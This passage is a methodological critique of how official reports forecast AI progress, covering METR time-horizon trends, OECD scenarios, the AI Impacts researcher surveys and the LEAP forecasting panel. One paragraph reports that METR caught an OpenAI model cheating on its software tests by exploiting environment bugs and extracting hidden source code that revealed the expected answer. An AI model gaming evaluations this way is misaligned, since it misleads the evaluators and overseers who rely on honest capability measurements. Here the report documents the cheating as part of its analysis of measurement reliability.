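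With *r* at 0.9, the formula becomes 70 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) months. As *n* grows, 0.9^*n* shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 70 months. Under this rule, infinitely many doublings therefore occur before June 2031, when the horizon becomes infinite. Equivalently, the horizon is proportional to 1/(70 − *m*)^6.6, where *m* is the number of months since August 2025.

Kwa and colleagues note that a future system with general human abilities could technically have an infinite horizon. But the June 2031 date comes entirely from the 10% figure, which the OECD admits is "relatively arbitrary", and not from the data. METR tested a similar curve, a hyperbolic one that also becomes infinite at a fixed date, on models released up to March 2025. The ordinary exponential fitted much better.

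The OECD sensibly ends the chart at one month, which avoids printing the extreme values. It assumes that the measure stops being a useful indicator of AI capabilities beyond that length. The accelerating curve reaches one month in July 2029, after 10.7 doublings, and the paper describes anything longer only as more than a month.

The alternative dates in the same annex are inconsistent with this limit. The OECD says that the accelerating scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30% faster, in 2034 if it came only 3% faster, and by 2037 with no acceleration. It does not state how long a task AI must complete for the scenario to have arrived. With a constant doubling time of seven months, the total number of doublings rises from 19.6 to 21.3 during 2037. If each doubling comes 3% faster, the total rises from 18.6 to 21.7 during 2034. The two dates therefore suggest a threshold of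 about 20 doublings.

The 2027 date also fits this, but it is a weak test of it. If each doubling is 30% faster than the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 23 months, so the date would fall in 2027 whether it took four doublings or any larger number. In the main version, where each doubling is 10% faster, the twentieth would come in September 2030.

Doubling 26 minutes twenty times gives about 450,000 hours, or more than 200 years of full-time work. To obtain 2034 and 2037, the OECD must therefore have extended the curve to tasks about 600 times longer than the point where, by its own account, the measure breaks down. Had it used one month as the threshold, both dates would have fallen in 2031. The alternative dates have no usable meaning in terms of task length, although they look like a test of how robust the scenario is.

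The OECD also sets its one-month limit at 43,830 minutes, or about 730 hours, which is a full calendar month, nights included. Human task times count only hours worked, so the comparable figure is METR's 167 hours. The OECD's limit is 4.4 times as long, a difference of about 15 months of progress at the constant rate. The executive summary says that if progress continues, AI systems in 2030 can perform many professional tasks that might take a human a month. The 150 hours in the table support this statement if a month means a working month, but they are only a fifth of the month used in the annex.

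The annex also gives GPT-5's 50% horizon as 217 minutes in the text but 137 minutes in a table. METR's figure at the time was 2 hours and 17 minutes, which is 137 minutes, so someone probably copied "2 h 17" as 217. The error does not affect the chart, which starts from the 80% horizon.

*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software industry, makes a similar extrapolation more carefully. It uses a working month of 167 hours and describes its dates as an extrapolation "if the fitted trend continues, not a forecast of product replacement". It also fits the trend to older models and compares the result with later ones. A government report could do all of this with little extra work.

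The OECD's annex is more useful for what it records about other kinds of work. From a METR study of several fields, it reports these horizons at a 50% success rate:

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 741 minutes | 2.5 months |
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months |
| Competition mathematics | 119 minutes | 2.9 months |
| Autonomous driving | 93 minutes | 20 months |
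| Web navigation | 2.5 minutes | 5 months |
| Computer use | 1.8 minutes | 4 months |
| Simulated robotics | 1.8 minutes | 6 months |

Extending each line from August 2025 to July 2030 gives about 12 hours for driving and more than 800 hours for computer use, although computer use starts 50 times lower. I would not rely on either number, since the OECD says there are fewer data outside software. But the table shows that the seven-month doubling time is specific to software tasks, so a report that applies it to AI in general needs a separate argument for doing so.

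### The choice of starting year

Even for software, the doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a new version of its measurements, with 228 tasks instead of 170, and fitted the trend over three periods. The last two columns of the table extrapolate the new estimates from GPT-5's revised 50% horizon of 214 minutes.

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year | GPT-5's horizon extended to July 2030 |
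|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x | about 2,000 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x | about 48,000 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x | about 4 million hours |

METR did not retest the three oldest models, so the first line of the new series still uses their old results. The first and last rows differ by a factor of about 2,000. METR also rounds 196 days to seven months, although it is closer to six and a half. Using a full seven months would reduce the 2,000 hours to about 1,200.

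Some of the apparent acceleration comes from the change of tasks. With the new suite, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lowering the earlier models' estimates and raising the later ones makes the trend line steeper, even though the models are the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and regards the new suite as an improvement overall.

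There are reasonable arguments for both a long and a short period. A long period includes more models and is less affected by a few unusual results. But its early points come from models that could only do tasks lasting seconds, such as picking a file from a list, and progress on those may be weak evidence of progress on projects lasting days. A short period reflects current training methods but has a small sample, and METR gives no confidence interval for the 89 days. If part of the recent progress came from a one-time shift of computing power into reasoning training, the trend over the short period would also overstate the rate that developers can sustain.

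For reports with evidence cut-offs in late 2025, a doubling time of seven months was a defensible and cautious choice. But Kwa and colleagues had already noted that o3 was above the long-run trend, and that if the 2024–2025 trend continued, agents would reach the one-month horizon earlier, in 2027 or even late 2026. The UN panel's range of four to seven months covers most of METR's estimates and is more useful to readers than a single figure.

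*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) treats the strikingly clear trend across very different tasks as a sign that METR is measuring something real. But equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and instead estimated the relationship from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

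The rise in the Safety Report's headline comparison, from under 10 minutes to about half an hour, took place largely on the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability produces a large gain in the horizon. It is therefore weaker evidence than it appears of how fast the next few doublings will come.

The flat stretch does not explain all of the recent acceleration. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists 50% horizons of 40 minutes for a December 2024 model and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The horizon doubled about every 3.4 months, and the whole increase was above 30 minutes. But the 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If the horizon were 5 hours, the doubling time over the same 14 months would be almost five months.

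### Measuring models that can do almost every task

A logistic curve can be estimated well when an agent succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. The best models of 2026 fail on so few of METR's tasks that there is little data to estimate the upper part of the curve. In its February 2026 progress report, METR calls even the expanded suite "nearly saturated" and concludes that the method needs still longer tasks.

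Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of these. No task is longer than 30 hours. An official statement based on this suite about tasks lasting weeks or months therefore extrapolates both from today's models to later ones and from the suite's tasks to longer ones.

The shortage of hard tasks has made the results sensitive to statistical choices that used to matter little. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure (METR, 2026). The procedure had included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too flat. For a strong model, a flatter curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, so the penalty inflated the horizon. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier models' horizons less.

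The note also explains that models occasionally fail very short tasks, and that these failures flatten the logistic curve. When METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The single number in an official report can therefore fall because a model has become more reliable on easy tasks.

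Other reasonable choices also change the result for Claude Opus 4.6. Its 50% horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes when publicly available tasks were excluded. Allowing for errors in the human times would lower the original figure by perhaps 25–40%, though METR is very unsure of this. These errors are large. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. METR still considers task selection the greatest source of uncertainty.

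These errors shift projected dates by months, whereas the choice of fitting period can shift them by years. If the doubling time is seven months, a 20% reduction is a third of a doubling and delays a date by about two months, and a 40% reduction delays it by about five. The correction of March 2026 therefore gave little reason to distrust the trend as a whole, but it did give good reason for caution when comparing two consecutive models.

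When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its web page in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five tasks are that long, and METR put the Mythos horizon at "at least 16 hours". Trend extrapolations should either treat such a figure as a lower bound or leave it out.

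Cheating makes measurement harder still. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the model's 50% horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts that involved cheating, and that METR trusted neither figure. The two figures are 4.6 doublings apart, which is almost three years of progress if the horizon doubles every seven months.

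Treating cheating as failure makes sense if the question is how much useful work the model will do, because a faked result is useless to the user. But it may understate what the model could do if it were unable to cheat, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. METR also believes that the prompts in its test software can affect how often models cheat. A model's skill at finding exploits is itself relevant to a report on risks, and a time horizon does not measure it. An assessment that cites a time horizon should state how the testers treated cheating and, in this case, that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post.

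METR has since moved away from relying on the old suite. For its September 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five separate tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. On 20 November it published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

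The revision adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

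These results give the Safety Report's caveat about tidy tasks more support than it had in February. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can check, such as code and mathematics, but a computer cannot check whether a research question is promising. If the gap between the two kinds of work persists, a trend in software tasks will overstate progress in the jobs where success is hardest to define. The new results do not show whether judgement is improving more slowly or only started from a lower level, because finding out would require testing several models over time.

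### The AI Security Institute's cyber series

The AI Security Institute has measured the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI models can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length doubles about every eight months (2.8x a year), and later revised the doubling time to 4.7 months (5.9x a year).

This series is a useful check on METR's because the institute runs its own tests. The doubling time also shortened in cybersecurity, which suggests that METR's change of tasks does not fully explain the acceleration. The two series are not fully independent, though, because both follow the leading models of the same few companies and both measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

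The institute reports the doubling time as a description of past test results and does not predict what task length models will reach by a given year. The later revision therefore did not make the earlier statement false as a description of the data then available. But a department responsible for network security has to plan ahead, and will probably make its own projection from the doubling time. Over two years, a doubling time of eight months gives an eightfold increase and one of 4.7 months gives a 34-fold increase. If the institute published both estimates together, with the models and dates behind each, the department could see how unstable the rate is without the institute having to forecast anything.

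## Surveys and interviews of AI researchers

A government can get the probabilities that fitted curves lack through expert elicitation, which means collecting specialists' judgements by survey or interview under a stated procedure. The longest-running example in AI is a survey that AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeated since 2016.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts invites researchers who have published in leading AI conferences and journals to take part in its surveys. It asks them when machines will match humans, how fast AI will progress, and how good or bad the results of that progress will be. The 2023 round, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. Researchers answered the latest round in December 2024, and AI Impacts published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The project's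 website calls the latest round the largest such survey at the time, but the 2023 round had more respondents.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press article, describes how AI Impacts ran the latest round of its survey. The group emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses, all of whom had published at one of six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

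The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. A separate question is about when machines could take over every occupation. The table shows the date by which respondents as a group gave each a 50% chance of happening.

| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
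| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for AI to perform every task hardly changed before 2023. The 352 respondents in 2016 gave 2061, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported 2060 from a separate 2019 survey that used a slightly looser definition. The date then moved 13 years closer in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, a period that included the release of ChatGPT.

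Some of that shift may come from a change in who answered, since AI Impacts recruited from two venues in 2022 and from six in 2023. Official reports should therefore not treat the difference between two rounds as a measure of how far researchers have changed their minds. Asking the same people twice avoids this problem. The 2019 survey did so with some respondents from 2016, and their forecast moved from 2062 to 2076. The group was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it shows little about the direction of opinion.

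AI Impacts fits a probability curve to each person's answers, averages the curves, and takes the year when the average reaches 50%, so the published date is also not a typical respondent's answer. Suppose one researcher expects a 50% chance within 10 years and another within 100. If each assumes a constant yearly chance, the average curve reaches 50% after 26 years, when the first researcher's probability is 84% and the second's is 16%. Neither researcher puts the 50% point at 26 years, and a report that quoted only this number would hide their disagreement.

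### How the wording changes the answer

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but respondents in 2023 put it 69 years later. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may explain part of it. AI Impacts has used both questions since the first round, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes. Each respondent receives a random selection of the questions, so a difference in who answered is unlikely to explain the gap.

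The gap between the two question wordings matters for reports that look ahead to 2030. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives a 10% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2027, but a 10% chance of full automation of occupations only by 2037. A government that wanted to be ready once the chance passed 10% would have almost no time left under the first wording and more than a decade under the second. If an assessment cites only one of these dates, its readers can't tell how much the date depends on the wording.

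The answer format can also affect the result. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the number of years until the chance of machine intelligence reached 10%, 50% and 90%. It asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone in the second group who answers 5%, 10% and 20% has given no date for 50%, so that date has to be estimated by fitting a curve to the answers. If the yearly chance is assumed constant, the estimate is about 124 years. Someone in the first group with the same outlook would give a number of years directly, and might well answer 60 or 80. The headline date of 2047 combines both groups, so it depends partly on the shape of the curve fitted for respondents who expect slow progress.

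The most quoted number in these surveys comes from AI Impacts' question about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% from 1,321 answers in 2023. In the 2024 round, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

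Although the median doubled, the mean rose by only about two percentage points, which suggests a smaller change in opinion. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% once slightly more than half of them give at least 10%. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the question. In 2024, the share was 51% across three versions of the question combined. This share is therefore a better summary than the median.

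Critics point out that only some of the respondents received this question. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about outcomes like extinction, and that the four versions used gave similar results. In 2023 the median was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is a good defence against the charge that one unusual question produced the result, but it does not show what researchers would have said without prompting. Portfolio reports that when another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

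A government cannot simply use either median as *p*, the probability of harm if nobody acts. The question about future AI advances has no deadline, so the 10% could refer to this decade or to the next several centuries. Researchers' answers also reflect any precautions they expect people to take, so the answers will be lower than *p* if they expect governments to act.

### Who answers, and who does not

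With a response rate of 10%, the result could be misleading if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Let *o* be the share of respondents who give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and suppose such people are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. Their share among all the researchers invited is then

*o* / (*o* + *k* × (1 − *o*))

With *o* at 51%, the true share is about a third if *k* is 2 and about a quarter if *k* is 3. In a discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a commenter made a similar calculation for the 2023 results and judged a threefold effect implausibly large, because the invitation said the survey was about progress in AI and did not mention its dangers. That seems right, though nobody has measured the effect. The 2023 paper found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about the characteristics AI Impacts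 could check, but these did not include the opinions of people who never replied.

A self-selected audience can give very different answers. People who came to the Harvard event, a public discussion of AI risk, answered a version of the same question before the discussion. Their mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the researchers in 2023. Self-selection is an obvious possible reason for the difference, though the paper on the event lists others, including a change in wording and the two years between the surveys.

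AI Impacts thinks that researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models are probably underrepresented among its respondents, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it recruits. Interviews can reach such researchers. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers from universities and leading companies, conducted in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth.

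Researchers at AI companies see unpublished results, but they have chosen to work on the technology and often have a financial stake in it. Academics have less of a stake but also less information. Either group could be wrong, so an assessment that relies on experts should state how many of them work at AI companies.

Selection bias is even stronger when the interviewer is promoting a cause. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews by Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. One put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and another put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it recruited through its own contacts and that safety staff are overrepresented. The interviews show that some well-informed insiders hold these views, but not how many do.

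### What official assessments take from the surveys

The five assessments compared here appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, too early to use the latest AI Impacts round. The most recent results they could have cited dated from October 2023, more than two years before the Safety Report's December 2025 cut-off.

In the Safety Report's section on capabilities by 2030, Bengio and colleagues rely on the OECD's scenarios and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which can question its panels repeatedly. They do not name the AI Impacts surveys there, so the best-known estimates of when machines will match humans play no visible part in the report's main discussion of the future. This is one section of one edition, and it does not establish that official reports in general have turned away from the older surveys.

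The section still depends heavily on expert opinion. Bengio and colleagues write seven times, counting a heading, that experts disagree, for example about whether exponential growth in inputs will continue and whether reasoning skills will carry over from mathematics to other fields. They give probabilities for opposing views on only one of these questions, the automation of AI research. On the others, readers cannot tell whether the experts are evenly divided or a few dissent from a large majority, which even a survey with a low response rate could have shown.

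It would be careless to present the 2024 round as what researchers think today, because its answers date from December 2024, before the incidents and pauses of summer 2026. When AI Impacts asked in that round which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the comparison does not prove that opinion has changed.

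### The OECD's survey of its expert group

The OECD has an Expert Group on AI Futures, which had more than 65 members by June 2024. In August 2023 it began surveying them about 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 possible solutions. Members had helped draw up the list, and they rated each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for actionability, meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will.

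The OECD also calculated the variance of the ratings to measure disagreement. If half the members rate a risk at 2 and half at 10, the average is 6, the same as if everyone had chosen 6, but the variance is 16 instead of zero. A minister who saw only the average would think the experts were mildly concerned, when half of them considered the risk the most important issue.

These ratings are useful for setting an agenda, but they cannot support a forecast. The OECD asked members to consider both the size of an impact and its probability when rating importance. A very unlikely catastrophe and a likely nuisance can therefore receive the same score, and readers cannot recover the probability from it. The survey also did not ask for dates. Members noticed that it focused more on impact than on the speed of development, and the OECD replied that later forecasting work would focus more on time.

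Some members also thought that people favour what they already know, and that this might explain why safety items scored well and risks were rated somewhat higher than benefits. The OECD nevertheless used the early results to sketch desirable and undesirable futures, drawing on items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the top half for actionability. Selecting items by actionability was reasonable for an exercise about policy choices, but it would be a mistake in a forecast, because a danger is no less likely when governments can do little about it.

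By June 2024 the list had shrunk to 38 risks, 21 benefits and 66 policy options, according to the OECD's summary of a later meeting. The OECD was by then preparing an exercise to compare experts' forecasts with those of superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their accurate record on earlier questions.

### Nine interviews and a finding of low confidence

For its 2026 paper on AI trajectories, the OECD interviewed nine specialists in computer science or robotics. It asked them eight questions:

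- what they were most uncertain about for the best systems of 2030
- what peak performance they expected systems to achieve reliably by then
- how much human involvement this would require
- what the best systems would still be unable to do reliably
- how capable the most general system or network of systems would be
- what evidence spoke for or against these expectations
- whether different capabilities would improve together or at different rates
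- when, if ever, systems with little or no human input would exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities

The interviewees expected faster progress in mathematics, programming and work in digital environments, and slower progress in robotics, creativity and open-ended social tasks. They had little confidence that they could predict when specific capabilities would appear, and their views differed widely.

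The interviews could not have produced probabilities, because none of the eight questions called for one. Even someone who is very unsure about 2030 can judge probabilities, for example that a standstill is less likely than continued progress. The last question invites a date, but the OECD reports only that some interviewees expected human-level systems in later decades and that others were sceptical even over decades. It summarises most answers with "some" and "others", although with nine people it could easily have given counts, as the study with 25 interviewees did for its main results.

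The interviews contain some information about likelihood. In chapter 4 the OECD writes that the performance its experts expected in 2030 matched the two middle scenarios, in which progress slows or continues, though all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. In the executive summary, it reports only that their views supported keeping all four scenarios. That is accurate, but the summary should also have included what the experts expected, even though nine people are far too few to turn this into a probability.

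### Seven names on both lists

The published lists of names show that the OECD interviews and the Safety Report are largely the same source for views of the future. Of the nine people the OECD interviewed, Yoshua Bengio chairs the Safety Report, and Fredrik Heintz, Nick Jennings, Susan Leavy, Gopal Ramchurn, Stuart Russell and Álvaro Soto are among its 24 Senior Advisers. (The OECD spells Heintz's first name "Friedrik" but lists the same university.) Jonas Sandbrink works at AISI, which houses the report's secretariat. Only Hiroshi Ishiguro, a roboticist at Osaka University, has no connection with the report in these lists.

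The OECD's review process overlaps as well. Its Expert Group on AI Futures reviewed the scenarios, and the OECD describes this review as validation against a broader group of experts. Russell co-chaired the group in 2023 and 2024. The OECD also thanks the Safety Report's two lead writers, one chapter lead and two secretariat members for their input.

Both organisations were open about this. They published their lists, and the Safety Report says it worked with the OECD on the scenarios. Close cooperation also has advantages, because two official bodies would confuse the governments they advise if they defined the same four futures differently.

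The overlap limits what agreement between the two documents can show. The agreement shows that the Safety Report's chair and a quarter of its Senior Advisers, when asked separately, said nothing that led the OECD to reject any of the four scenarios. A contradiction would have been informative. But the agreement adds the views of at most two people who were not already involved in the Safety Report as chair or advisers, and one of them works for AISI. A government that reads in both documents that progress could stall or accelerate should count this as one judgement.

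The overlap is less of a problem for the finding of wide disagreement. People who work on the same report and read the same drafts will probably become more alike in their views, so the nine may well disagree less than the field as a whole. The absence of company researchers also reduces the disagreement in the sample, because they tend to expect faster progress than academics do.

### Whether people who build AI can predict it

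AI researchers know mathematics and software, but predicting when machines will do every job also requires a view on investment, chip supply, regulation and the behaviour of employers, and they have no special training in these. They also get little of the feedback that improves forecasting, since nobody scores most of their predictions and the most important ones may not be testable for decades.

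Émile Torres of Case Western Reserve University objected to the 2023 survey on the grounds that such polls "don't have a good track record". Breezy Scroll, which reported the remark, also cites 2012 research that found experts' long-term predictions about AI no more accurate than the public's. Such a comparison can use only predictions whose dates have passed, so it is weak evidence about forecasts for the 2040s. The surveys themselves provide more direct evidence. Respondents' answers to two versions of nearly the same question were 69 years apart, which indicates that they had no settled view of the future. The group's forecast also moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year, which indicates that it had not foreseen the progress of 2022 and 2023.

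The survey paper acknowledges much of this. Gizmodo quotes it as stating that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth", though they can be one part of the evidence. Defenders of surveys can add that they are direct evidence of what researchers believe, whether or not those beliefs are correct. The 2024 results contradict the frequent claims by politicians and companies that experts agree the danger is imaginary, or that they agree disaster is close. Even if worried researchers were three times as likely to answer as others, about a quarter of those invited would still give catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

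The answers also show that many optimists and pessimists are uncertain. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. A report that only divides experts into optimists and pessimists omits this uncertainty, which matters for policy because many optimists may also support precautions. In the 2024 round, 72% of respondents wanted more research on AI safety, although only 34% favoured slower development.

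Survey respondents disagree partly because they expect different things to happen and partly because they read the question differently. One researcher may take "every task" to mean work at a computer, while another includes nursing and plumbing. The two could give dates decades apart even if they expect AI to have the same capabilities in 2040. A questionnaire with fixed answers cannot separate these two causes, but an interviewer can ask what the respondent had in mind.

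## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Organisers of forecasting panels write questions that later events will settle, ask each member for a probability or a quantity, combine the answers, and score them once the outcomes are known. Panels try to avoid two problems with surveys. Few researchers who answer a survey about 2040 will learn how accurate their answers were, and many survey questions are too loosely worded to score.

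A question is resolvable if it names a quantity, a date and a source for the answer. "When will machines match human mathematicians?" has none of these. A better question is what the highest score of any AI model on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test such models, will be by the end of 2027, according to Epoch AI. Two people who answer this differently expect different things, which is not always true of people who give different survey answers about "every task". However, governments want to know about jobs and weapons, and a test score is only indirect evidence about either.

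### Scoring and combining forecasts

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance therefore scores

- (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it happens
- (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so anyone with an average above 0.25 would have done better by doing the same.

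The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. Exaggerating a danger to attract attention, or playing it down to seem sensible, makes the expected score worse, a penalty that ordinary surveys lack.

One outcome reveals little about a forecaster. Suppose a certain kind of event happens 8% of the time. A forecaster who always says 20% will score worse than one who always says 8%, but only by 0.0144 per question on average. Chance affects the scores much more, so it would take about 80 independent questions for the gap to reach twice its standard error. For a government, a forecaster's record over many questions is therefore much better evidence than one famous success.

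Combining forecasts usually improves accuracy. If two people give 40% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, an average of 0.20. Their average forecast, 60%, has a squared error of only 0.16. The average forecast's squared error is never larger than the forecasters' average squared error, and the difference equals the variance of their forecasts (here 0.2² = 0.04). But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone shares. If a whole panel has read the same misleading study, adding members who have also read it will not correct the error.

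Scoring forecasts against outcomes does little to help governments judge forecasts about distant dates. A forecast about 2050 can't be scored until 2050, after governments have made the decisions it was meant to inform. Forecasts of human extinction are even harder to evaluate, because they can only be scored if extinction hasn't happened, and in that case the lowest probability always scores best.

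Organisers have two partial remedies. They can also ask near-term questions and give more weight to the people who do well on them. However, skill at predicting next year's test scores may not carry over to forecasts about 2050. They can also score long-range forecasts against other people's forecasts. This gives a result at once, but it rewards forecasters for guessing what others think, even when the others are wrong.

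### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The 2026 Safety Report takes most of its panel forecasts from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a two-year grant of $1,071,000 to create the panel, under the funder's programme on risks from advanced AI. The panel has not produced the alarming results that a funder with this concern might welcome. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the vast majority of its forecasts fall far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

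LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers to questions about AI in science and medicine from 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The experts were 97 research staff at policy think tanks, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 57 people from industry. Computer scientists therefore made up less than a quarter of the experts behind LEAP's "median expert" results. That mix suits questions about how society will adopt AI. For a question about test scores, a report should ideally also give the computer scientists' median.

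The LEAP panel receives new questions every month, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, and the subject changes from wave to wave. The fourth wave, for instance, covered AI research, the valuations and hiring of technology companies, and the building of very large data centres. Wave 8 was the first to repeat a question from the opening wave of summer 2025, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Questioning the same panel again should track changes in opinion more reliably than the AI Impacts surveys, which recruit new respondents for each round. But by wave 8, LEAP had asked about most subjects only once, so it could not yet show how opinion on them had changed.

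The institute uses the median of the experts' answers, which is the middle answer when they are ordered by size. The median expert gives a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. If one expert changed an answer from 70% to 99%, the median would stay the same. This protects the result from a few extreme views, but it also hides them, and they may matter if the question is about a catastrophe. A judge will also have to decide what counts as substantial assistance.

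Murphy and colleagues also measured how much the forecasts vary. The total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within each expert's own forecast + variance between the experts' central forecasts

Each part accounts for roughly half of the total variance. The whole panel's standard deviation is therefore about 1.4 times (√2) that of a typical member. A government that asked one well-chosen expert for an honest range would still get one that was almost a third too narrow. Reports that quote only a median leave out both kinds of uncertainty.

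One LEAP question shows how easily a published summary can change a forecast's meaning. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each description best matched events. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute first presented this predicted share of panelists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

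The two statements are different. If every expert were certain that exactly 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" in 2030, the average answer would be 23%, even though everyone expected most of the panel to choose something else. The average would also be 23% if every expert saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid". A probability therefore can't be calculated from the average alone. After readers pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*. The institute deserves credit for the correction, but a project that specialises in such questions had still published the error. Officials who copy a percentage from a forecasting report should first check what question the experts answered.

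### The forecasts in the Safety Report

The Safety Report's section on capabilities by 2030 contains three forecasts from LEAP and one set from a separate pilot study, for which Bengio and colleagues cite METR. None of these numbers appears in the executive summary or in the section's key information box.

| Forecast | Result | Claim it supports | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath accuracy | 50% chance of reaching 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030 | Problem-solving will make major progress | Basis of a finding, but not a headline one |
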